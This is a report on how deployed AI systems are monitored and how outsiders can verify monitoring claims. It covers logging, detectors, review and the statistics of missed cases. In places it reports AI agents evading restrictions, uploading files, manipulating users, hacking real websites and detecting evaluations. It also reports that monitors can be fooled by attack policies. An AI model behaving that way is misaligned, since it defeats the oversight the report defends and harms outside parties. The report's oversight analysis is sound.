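# Transparent monitoring of deployed AI systems: how it is done, and what it means for law and trust

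## What monitoring is and what makes it transparent

Monitoring an AI system means recording and checking what it does while it is in use. An organisation that runs a chatbot or an automated assistant usually keeps a log, which is a timestamped record of the system's inputs, outputs, settings and calls to other software. Most logs are too long for people to read in full, so the organisation searches them with detectors. A detector can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or a second AI model, and it flags activity that may need review. Staff then examine the flagged activity and decide whether to correct the system, suspend an account or do nothing.

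The practice comes from ordinary software. By 2008, software teams were settling on DevOps, a way of working that builds automated checks into development and operation, and a version for machine learning followed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe this history in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In their view, these tools cover only a small part of what the more advanced AI systems need.

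Monitoring is transparent to the extent that people outside the organisation can find out what it involves and check the organisation's claims about it.

### The parties

An invented case shows who is involved in monitoring. A public agency runs a housing-benefit assistant that it built on a commercial model. The assistant advises applicants, pre-sorts their claims and handles 100,000 conversations a day.

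The developer is the company that made the model, the host runs it on its servers, and the deployer, here the agency, puts it to use. One body can fill several of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and provides the application. Microsoft, by contrast, hosts a model that Mistral developed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough hardware can become a host, and there may be nobody who can collect usage data at scale.

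The users are the applicants who type questions. The system also affects people who never use it, such as a child in an applicant's household. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) treats these affected people as a separate group, with good reason, because they have no conversation to look back on and may not know that an AI system was involved. NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists more actors, including cloud companies, app stores and academic researchers.

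Auditors and regulators both examine the organisation from outside. An auditor checks the organisation's systems, records and claims against evidence. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the organisation. How an auditor's work relates to monitoring is not fully settled, and NIST's *New Report*, a summary page from March 2026, lists it among the open questions. Usually, the organisation monitors its own system all the time, while an auditor has a defined task.

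### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test models before releasing them, and careful deployers also test the finished product. These tests provide a baseline, but they cannot show how the system will behave in use.

One reason is that the same model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this variation on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. They drew six answers to each question from each of 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, the probability that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of the four variants four times.

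To see why the score drops, suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries. Its single-try score is 5/6, or 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those six answers avoid the wrong one, so the chance that all four are correct is 33%. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed and gave the models no tools, so their percentages do not predict error rates on benefit claims. There too, however, a test that asks each question once overstates how dependable the system is.

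Scale makes this worse. If each conversation with the housing assistant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a seriously wrong answer, a test of 500 conversations has about a 61% chance of finding none. Once deployed, the assistant would give about 100 such answers a day.

The way people use a system also changes. Stein and Dunlop point out that a system may perform differently in a new context or once someone connects it to a web browser or calculator, and that nobody can foresee every use. If the government changes the benefit rules, advice that was right in the test becomes wrong even though the model is the same.

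Faults can arise in the infrastructure around a model after its release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of answers from Claude, the company's AI model, in August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but the company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Testing the model before release could not have found these bugs, because they arose later.

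Models may also behave differently when tested, since Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that someone was evaluating them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an outside audit's conclusion can be accurate when it is made but become misleading within days or weeks.

### NIST's definition and its six categories

In NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment monitoring" as any measurement, continuous or not, made after a system enters "at least partial working operation". This includes tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It excludes measures of the wider world, such as how fast AI spreads through an economy.

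The definition is broad enough to cover both a monthly check of fifty answers and a detector that scans every message. An organisation that says it "monitors" its system therefore reveals very little unless it also says what it measures and how often.

Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the report. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. In all, about 200 outside experts took part, alongside staff from more than ten federal agencies. At the same time, the team reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and following citations until it had 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The team based an early draft of the categories partly on how three language models classified the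 paper abstracts, and workshop attendees criticised later drafts.

Six categories came out of this. The table gives the guiding question for each, with an example from the housing-benefit assistant.

| Category | Guiding question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The agency compares a sample of answers with the current benefit rules |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Engineers track slow replies and outages |
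| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Researchers ask applicants whether they understood the advice |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | A detector looks for messages that try to trick the assistant into moving a claim up the queue |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | A lawyer checks that the log keeps personal data no longer than the law allows |
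| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Analysts check whether speakers of one language give up on their claims more often than others |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, wrong advice about a legal entitlement is a failure of function and may also be a failure of compliance. The last category also fits poorly with a definition that leaves out social indicators. The wording only partly resolves this, because the property to be measured belongs to the system, and the agency may not be able to observe the wide effects that property has.

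The report is evidence of what practitioners worry about, not of how well any method works. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the two smaller events were by invitation. Still, human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. According to the report, this could mean that researchers have neglected the human side.

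### Watching the system and watching its users

Monitoring can track the AI system or the people who use it. The difference matters a great deal to an applicant but is barely visible in the log.

One entry from the housing assistant contains the time, the model version, a woman's question about whether she can still claim now that her partner has moved out, the call that fetched her file, and the answer. Using only entries like this one, an engineer can group them by model version to learn whether wrong answers became more common after an update, and an investigator can group them by applicant to learn who has separated, who is behind with the rent and who has asked about undeclared income.

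Some monitoring of users is deliberate and easy to defend. Stein and Dunlop report that some providers scan conversations to find state-backed hackers and close their accounts. They also compare the extreme form of such scanning with proposals to scan private WhatsApp messages, and warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom. That warning applies directly to a public agency. Stein and colleagues also observe that users and application developers often expect privacy from the host, which may still process anonymized usage data for safety or commercial reasons.

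Removing names from logs protects users less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can let a third party work out who a user is, even when the identifier reveals nothing. One workshop attendee asked whether staff could review logs for reliability at all, and "how do we do that in a privacy preserving manner?" Since the same log can be used to check reliability and to monitor users, the difference lies in the rules about who may search it, by what key, and what they may do with the results. To tell which kind of monitoring is taking place, outsiders need to see those rules as well as the list of recorded data.

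### Three degrees of transparency

Suppose the agency makes this claim: "we review all flagged conversations". Outsiders can stand in three different positions towards it.

Disclosure means that the agency says what it monitors and what it finds. It publishes the sentence, perhaps with a monthly count of flags. An applicant then knows that flags exist and that the agency has promised to review them. She cannot tell from this whether a review is ten minutes of a caseworker's attention or a single click, or whether the sentence is true.

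Inspectability means that an outsider can look at the records or the process. The agency lets an auditor open the review queue, read the notes and sit beside the reviewers. She will notice if there were 300 flags last Tuesday but only 240 notes. But she depends on the agency for the list of flags, so she won't know if a manager deleted 50 awkward ones before she arrived.

Verifiability means that an outsider can check the claim without taking the agency's word for it. The auditor needs a list of flags that nobody can shorten unnoticed, for instance in a tamper-evident log, where later changes and deletions leave a trace. She matches every flag to a review. She also reruns the detector on conversations she picks herself, to see whether it produces the flags in the log.

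Even a verified claim may be weak evidence that the monitoring works. If the agency sets its detector to flag only ten conversations out of 100,000, staff can review all ten, and the auditor can verify that they did, while nearly every real problem goes unseen.

In practice, verifiability is a matter of degree. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks or months and largely take the company's statements at face value. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, partly through tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Their scheme does not cover organisations that only deploy other people's models, as the housing agency does, but they add that an audit of such an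 organisation is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Who needs to see what

Different people need different information about a system, so transparency should be tailored to each group rather than increased for everyone. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) build on this principle in *IEEE P7001*, a draft technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, from robots to chatbots. They distinguish users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. They rate a system from 0 to 5 for each group separately, so it can score well for one group and badly for another. For users of a robot, the scale starts with a manual and rises to a function that answers "what would you do if …?" For accident investigators, it starts with a recording device, and the upper levels require a log of the reasons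 for the robot's main decisions.

Their definition of transparency requires the information to be honest. That is a sound demand to make of a designer, but a reader cannot tell an honest statement from a dishonest one by looking at it, which is why auditors and regulators need more than statements. Applied to the monitoring of the housing assistant, the same approach gives roughly this:

| Who | What they need to see | What they need it for |
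|---|---|---|
| Users | A plain notice that an AI system is answering, what it records, who may read the record and how to object | Deciding what to type and how far to rely on the advice |
| Auditors | Log entries of their own choosing, detector settings, every flag with its review, and the dates of changes to the system | Testing the agency's claims |
| Regulators | Results of monitoring and audits, reports of serious incidents, and the underlying records on demand | Deciding whether to step in |

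These needs conflict. The auditor wants raw conversations, which no applicant would want the agency to publish, and fraudsters could use a public list of detector settings to word their claims to avoid detection. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency conflicts with privacy and security, and would use an ethical risk assessment to decide how transparent each system should be. Brundage and colleagues would have independent experts see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. The applicant must then trust the auditor instead of the agency, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

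## How a deployed system is monitored, step by step

An auditor examining a problem six months later can use only the records left by each monitoring step, from the creation of the first log entry to its deletion. Whoever builds the monitoring therefore has to decide in advance which records each step will keep.

### Logging

A detector can search only what someone stored. Attendees at NIST's workshops described a general lack of standards for monitoring, as Rao and colleagues report, so the housing agency would probably have to draw up its own list of log fields. A useful entry might contain these:

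| Field | What it holds | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | A running number without gaps, and the time | Notice missing entries and put events in order |
| Conversation code | A code shared by every record of one conversation | Reconstruct the whole exchange |
| User code | A pseudonym, with the key to the real name stored elsewhere | See whether one applicant had repeated trouble, without learning who she is |
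| Model snapshot | The fixed version of the model that answered | Compare answers before and after an update |
| Settings | The versions of the standing instructions, the benefit rules and the detectors in force | Rerun the case under the same conditions |
| Input | The applicant's message and any document the system fetched | Judge whether the answer fits the question |
| Tool calls | Each call to other software, with what went out and what came back | See what the system did as well as what it wrote |
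| Output | The text the applicant received, and any version that a filter replaced | Check the advice against the rules |
| Detector results | Each detector's score and threshold | Recount the flags |
| Review and action | The reviewer's code, the times, the decision and the reason | Match flags to reviews |
| Deletion date | When the agency will delete the content, and under which rule | Tell a planned gap from a suspicious one |

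A product name does not identify the snapshot, because the company can replace the model behind the name. An investigator may also need to know which server handled a request. In 2025, for example, infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers.

Logging gets harder when the assistant acts through other software. The call that fetches an applicant's file leaves one record in the chat service and another in the benefits database, and the two systems' clocks may differ by several seconds. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. They also cite a warning that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same moment.

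A shared conversation code solves much of the problem of linking requests, but only if every system passes it on. Without one, the host sees unconnected requests. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's research, the company cannot reliably link requests to its public API (the interface other companies' software uses to call its models) into complete agent sessions.

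### Who holds which records

As the deployer, the agency knows most about how people use the assistant. It holds the applicants' files, the standing instructions it gave the model and, later, the outcome of each claim, but it cannot look inside the model. The host holds the requests that reached its servers and the results of any detectors it runs on them, but it does not learn whether a caseworker later corrected the advice. A developer that leaves the hosting to another company may not see how people use the model at all. Rao and colleagues cite a study of model transparency which found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors use and shares the findings.

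Some AI use does not appear in the agency's log. Workshop attendees worried about employees who use AI services through personal accounts. If a caseworker pastes a claim into a chatbot on her own phone, the chatbot's host has a record of it but the agency does not.

A zero-retention agreement can widen the gaps, because the host does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs after answering and so has nothing to search later. Organisations with sensitive data have good reasons to want this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from the safety investigations it runs with Clio, its tool for summarising conversations. If the housing agency signed such an agreement, its own log would be the only copy of each conversation.

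The parties cannot simply pool what they have. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that activity logs may contain personal data which a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also block sharing. One workshop attendee asked when companies should report problems up the supply chain and when down it. A contract can answer that before anything goes wrong. For the housing assistant, it should settle at least the following:

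- which party logs which fields, and which code lets them match their records
- how the host names snapshots, and how much notice it gives before changing one
- whether the host runs its own detectors on the agency's traffic, and whether it tells the agency when it blocks an answer or sends a request to another model
- who reviews which flags, and how quickly each party reports an incident to the other
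- how long each party keeps its records, and who can stop their deletion
- which records an auditor or regulator may open, and on what legal basis the parties may share personal data
- what happens to the logs when the contract ends

If the contract has no clause on blocking, the agency's log might show only an empty answer, and its engineers could spend days looking for a fault in their own software. A small agency may not get all of these terms from a large vendor. If it doesn't, it should at least write down which records it lacks, so that an auditor doesn't assume the log is complete.

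### Detection

The simplest detector is a rule. The agency could flag every answer that names a weekly payment above the legal maximum, or every tool call that changes an applicant's bank details. A rule catches only the problems its author foresaw, but an auditor can read it, rerun it on the log and get the same flags.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and gives each new conversation a score. The organisation sets a threshold and flags every conversation that scores above it. Classifiers handle varied wording better than rules do, but it is hard to tell why a classifier gave a high score. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. Since most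 conversations with the housing assistant involve personal information, a classifier trained on general chat might flag many ordinary claims.

For an outsider, the useful records are the classifier's version, its threshold and the date of every change to it, and all the scores, including the low ones. If the agency stores only the flags, nobody can find out later how many conversations scored just below the threshold.

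A model judge is a second language model with written instructions, for example to decide whether an answer contradicts the current benefit rules. It can follow an argument across several messages and write down the reasons for its verdict. But it costs more to run than a rule and may give different verdicts on the same text.

The wording of the instructions strongly affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude for a criticism of every conversation, it will find one each time, however small. They should therefore allow an answer such as "nothing notable". If a judge flags problems in 30% of conversations, an auditor needs the judge's exact instructions to interpret that figure.

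The organisation has to measure separately how often a detector errs, by testing it on cases where the truth is known.

### Drift statistics

Rules, classifiers and judges usually check one conversation at a time. A drift statistic compares data from whole periods to detect changes in the system's inputs or outputs, so it requires a baseline. Workshop attendees asked whether anyone had established a baseline for the systems under discussion, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review.

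A common measure is the population stability index. The analyst sorts conversations into categories, works out each category's share in an old and a new period, and then calculates:

index = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a share grows and negative when it shrinks, so their product is positive either way and every change adds to the total.

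Suppose that in March, 50% of the housing assistant's conversations were about eligibility, 30% about documents and 20% about rent arrears, and that in April the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Topic | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Documents | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rent arrears | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

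The index is about 0.06. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means a small shift, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate one, and above 0.25 a large one.

The rule of thumb does not adjust for the number of conversations. With 100 in each period, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.04 on average, so 0.06 would be little evidence of a real shift. At 100,000 conversations a day, chance contributes almost nothing, and the "small" shift means that 10,000 more conversations a day are about rent arrears, which the agency should investigate.

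Changes in rare topics barely affect the index. If questions from people facing eviction within days rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of conversations, or from 100 to 500 a day, the index would be only about 0.006. The agency would need to count rare but urgent topics separately.

The index also doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so it can miss a change in the benefit rules if applicants keep asking the same questions. To catch that, staff have to compare a sample of answers with correct ones, but Rao and colleagues cite research which found that such reference answers are often late, costly or unavailable. An auditor can recompute the index from the category counts in a minute, but she needs longer to check the sorting into categories, which a model probably did.

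### Summaries in place of conversations

All these methods look for problems staff already had in mind. To find unexpected problems, staff would have to read a great many conversations, which is slow and intrusive. Anthropic built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to summarize the conversations instead.

In Clio, the system Tamkin and colleagues describe, a model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its topic, leaving out private details. Software converts these notes into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar conversations with k-means, a standard clustering method. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, and a last check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. The analyst sees the groups and their sizes but no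 conversations.

A public agency could afford this. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations, one day's traffic for the housing assistant, costs $48.81. In their test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. Clio can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

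Aggregation loses detail. If the minimum group size were 50, the results would omit a group of twelve applicants whom the assistant had wrongly told to reapply. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

In spring 2026, three outside research teams each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations and received only categories and percentages. Errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The company withheld one whole set of results from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

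Researchers disagree about how well the summaries protect privacy. Anthropic gave the groups from these studies to privacy testers at Imperial College London, who could not identify any user in two weeks. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and what they extracted was almost always correct. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult on the live system. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit does not rule it out. Until someone settles this, the housing agency should not promise applicants that a minimum group size makes them anonymous.

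Anthropic also uses Clio to investigate users. For this safety work, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that the tool never analyses a specific individual's behaviour, which therefore holds for research but not for safety investigations. An outsider needs to know which settings were on in each run to judge how such a tool affects privacy, so the organisation should log them.

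### Human review

If detectors flagged 1% of the housing assistant's conversations, reviewers would receive 1,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 83 hours, a full day's work for about eleven people.

A developer can put further filters between the detector and the reviewers to reduce the number of cases they must review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that later filters in Anthropic's monitoring can discard activity that a monitor has already flagged. An outsider who sees only the reviewed cases would not learn of the discarded ones, so the log should also record each discarded flag and the filter that removed it.

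For every case that reaches a person, the record should show who reviewed it, when the reviewer opened and closed it, what material they had, what they decided and why. The times let an auditor tell a careful review from a single click. The agency could also give a random sample of cases to a second reviewer who does not know the first decision. If the two reviewers often disagree, the written criteria are probably too vague.

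At this step, staff read what applicants wrote in confidence. Tamkin and colleagues report that at Anthropic only a few designated staff may read flagged conversations, in a secure environment. A record of who opened which conversation lets an auditor check whether staff follow such a rule, and also gives the applicant some protection.

Attendees also told NIST that it is often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. The agency needs a written plan that assigns each kind of finding to a person with the power to act on it. A reviewer who discovers that the assistant is misquoting a deadline can't do much if only the vendor can change the model and nobody knows whom to call there.

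### Action

The organisation can warn the user, block an answer or a tool call, reroute the request to another model, suspend the account or report the case to someone else. It has to monitor live, while the system is working, to block or reroute. Offline monitoring examines activity afterwards, when staff can correct a mistake but no longer prevent it. But with live blocking, a false alarm might stop an applicant who is using the housing assistant from sending a document on the last possible day.

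Each action requires a different record. For a warning, the log should include the exact text and the time the user saw it. For a block, it should include the blocked answer or call, so that someone can later judge whether the block was right. For a rerouted request, it must identify the model that answered and should show whether the applicant was notified. For a suspension, it must include the rule, the evidence, the name of the person who decided and the outcome of any appeal. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information on how developers respond to violations of their policies or whether they offer appeals.

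Automatic suspension is especially risky when the evidence is a pattern across many accounts, because an innocent user may resemble the guilty ones. Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

Reports can leave a public record. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives the groups behind them internal names. Other companies and researchers can compare these cases with their own evidence. But Anthropic chose which cases to include, so readers cannot tell from them how many others it found or missed.

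### Retention and deletion

Stored conversations put the people in them at risk, so the agency should delete the records when it no longer needs them, within any periods the law sets. But an organisation that notices a failure late can investigate it only if the records still exist. Two cases at Anthropic illustrate this.

From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal testing had switched off the blocking and, by accident, the classifiers' log entries. Anthropic still had the conversations and later searched them with a newer model. People examined 62 of the high-risk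 ones, and Anthropic found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

A detector that is switched off leaves the same empty record as one that finds nothing. The agency can tell them apart if each detector also logs how many conversations it examines every hour. With these counts, the agency would have been unlikely to overlook a switched-off detector for eleven months.

In the other case, which concerns tests rather than deployment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. TheZvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company noticed them only in this review, which events at OpenAI had prompted. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, then complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of test the runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that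 there were no other incidents. Outsiders cannot judge the search by the number of runs unless they know what Anthropic left out.

When the agency deletes conversations, it should add a log entry, without personal content, that gives their number and dates, the rule that applied and the person responsible. It can also keep the scores, decisions and snapshot names for longer than the text. Once the text is deleted, an auditor could still check that every flag led to a review, but not whether the reviewer was right. If an applicant complains or sues, the agency should suspend deletion of the records about her.

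### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report about their own monitoring

AI companies also monitor the agents that their own staff use. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it does this for its internal coding agents, which write and run software. A model judge, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of each task, including the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls. The monitoring covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. More serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

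The judge found agents that tried to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet and slip manipulative instructions to users. OpenAI attributed this to models being too eager to complete their tasks. It had seen no sabotage, deliberate underperformance or scheming (the covert pursuit of the model's own goals).

Less than 0.1% of the traffic is unmonitored. It comes mainly from custom and local set-ups, and OpenAI said it was working to monitor these too. Because this traffic is not a random sample, the clean result for the monitored traffic may not apply to it.

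Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). The monitor looks for things the agent was not supposed to do, for example erasing data. In most cases found so far, an agent had misread its instructions or pushed too hard towards a goal. For Google's consumer products, *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a mix of automated systems and human review, drawing on logs, user feedback, social media and trusted partners. It does not specify how much of the traffic Google examines.

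Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic offline monitoring of the company's coding tool, checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in its commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that by August Anthropic was running two offline monitors over internal traffic at various sampling rates. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, examines all outputs with extended reasoning from common agent set-ups, but receives only the outputs themselves. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has also expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents, a claim too vague to test.

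OpenAI's claims are more specific, and it is possible to work out what an outsider would need in order to check them:

| OpenAI's claim | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The monitoring covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic | A count of all agent tasks from a source other than the monitoring system |
| Serious cases go to reviewers within 30 minutes | The times at which each task ended, the judge flagged it and the case reached a reviewer |
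| The judge flags every case that employees reported independently | The employees' reports and the matching flags |
| No sabotage or scheming has come to light | The stored tasks, the judge's instructions and its results on planted examples |

An auditor with these records could settle the claims about coverage and delay by counting. The match with employees' reports is just as easy to verify, but GovAI observes that it means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The last claim would stay uncertain even with full access, because a judge can flag only what it detects.

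GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot use published information alone to assess how effective either OpenAI's or Anthropic's offline monitoring is. Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing harm, and publishes how often the monitors flag them. It does not publish what share of those records pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI wants companies to report that share, along with the share that reviewers then escalate, the delay before detection and the coverage for each type of deployment. It adds that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

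## Measuring and reporting what monitoring misses

A company whose detector scans every conversation can truthfully say that it monitors everything, even if the detector misses almost every problem. That claim describes only coverage, the share of activity that is monitored. To judge the monitoring, an outsider also needs to know its recall (the share of real problems it flags), its precision (the share of flags that are correct) and its delay (the time from a problem to its discovery and correction).

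Coverage limits recall. If a detector flags 90% of the harmful answers in the conversations it checks, but checks only 60% of conversations, it catches 54% of all harmful answers, assuming they are equally common in the other 40%. That may not hold, because unchecked traffic can be unusual, like the custom set-ups that OpenAI's coding-agent monitoring leaves out.

Incidents can go undiscovered for months. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and that independent researchers discovered this only shortly before the article appeared in November. Agents in a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also took action against real people. AISI now monitors such tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

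For the housing agency, the delay that matters is the time until the applicant receives a correction. If she has a month to appeal, a correction in the fifth week comes too late. An average delay can also be misleading, because it includes only the problems that somebody found.

### What the flags contain

Suppose that 0.1% of the housing assistant's 100,000 daily conversations contain harmful advice, such as a wrong deadline. The agency's detector flags 90% of these and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones. An average day then looks like this:

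| | Harmful advice | No harmful advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 flags, 90 are correct, a precision of 8.3%, so reviewers open about eleven harmless conversations for every harmful one. Precision is low because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, and a 1% error rate on them produces far more false flags than there are harmful conversations. Reviewing the flags would occupy about twelve people all day, and a reviewer who has dismissed fifteen false alarms in a row may not read the next flag carefully.

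This detector is right about 98,991 of the 100,000 conversations, so a vendor could still advertise it as 99% accurate, even though a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Precision is easy to improve if recall is allowed to fall. Suppose the agency raises the threshold, so that the detector flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations but also only 60% of harmful ones. The number of flags falls to 160 a day, which two people can review, and precision rises to 37.5%. If the agency published only its precision, its monitoring would appear to have improved, even though the number of missed cases had risen from 10 to 40.

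Once staff have reviewed the flags, the agency knows the first row of the table. It does not know how many of the 98,911 unflagged conversations are harmful, so it cannot calculate recall.

### Why the misses are hard to count

The obvious check is to review a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Suppose staff read 500 and find no harmful advice.

If a share p of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that n random reviews find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

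(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 500 clean reviews, the agency can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%.

At 0.6% of 98,911 conversations, the detector would miss about 590 cases a day. Its recall would then be 90 out of 680, or 13%, so we can't tell from the sample whether the detector is good or very poor.

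To bring the limit down to 20 missed cases a day, staff would have to read about 14,800 unflagged conversations without finding any harmful advice. At five minutes each, that is about 165 working days for one person. The agency would also need luck:

| True number of missed cases a day | Chance that 500 reviews find none | Chance that 14,800 reviews find none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 22% |
| 20 | 90% | 5% |
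| 100 | 60% | Almost 0 |
| 590 | 5% | Almost 0 |

If the detector misses ten cases a day, as in the example, the larger sample would probably include at least one of them. Finding just one would raise the limit from 20 a day to about 32. The agency could therefore have a detector with 90% recall, pay for 14,800 reviews and still be unable to show that the detector misses fewer than 20 cases a day.

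Staff can spread the work out by reviewing 500 conversations a day for 30 days, which gives 15,000, but the result is then an average for the month and may hide a fault that lasted one day. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise all the harmful advice they read. If they recognise only 80% of it, the limit from 500 clean reviews rises from 590 to about 740 a day.

### Scores, planted cases and complaints

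Most reviews in a random sample go to conversations that are obviously harmless. Missed cases are most likely to be among the conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, so the agency can review more of those. Suppose eight of the ten missed cases are among the 5,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Then 1,000 reviews in that group would find 1.6 cases on average, against 0.1 for 1,000 reviews spread over all unflagged conversations. If staff reviewed one in five conversations in the group, the analyst has to count each case found there as five to correct for the uneven sampling.

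This method relies on scores from the detector it is supposed to check. If the detector handles Somali badly, it may assign a low score to wrong advice in Somali, and that advice ends up among the 94,000 conversations that staff hardly review. Even if staff reviewed 500 of those and found no missed cases, there could still be about 560 a day.

Planting test cases avoids the need to search for rare events. An auditor or someone else outside the review team writes conversations in which the assistant gives harmful advice, mixes them into the traffic that the detector examines and keeps a sealed list of them. If the detector flags 270 of 300 planted cases, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 93%. The planted cases also test whether reviewers dismiss correct flags. Staff must remove the planted cases before counting real ones.

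The interval allows for chance but not for the possibility that the planted cases are easier to detect than real ones. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks by AI agents, depending on how the testers generated the attacks. If the housing detector's miss rate varied as much, it could miss as few as one harmful conversation every five days or as many as 23 a day, given the same 100 a day.

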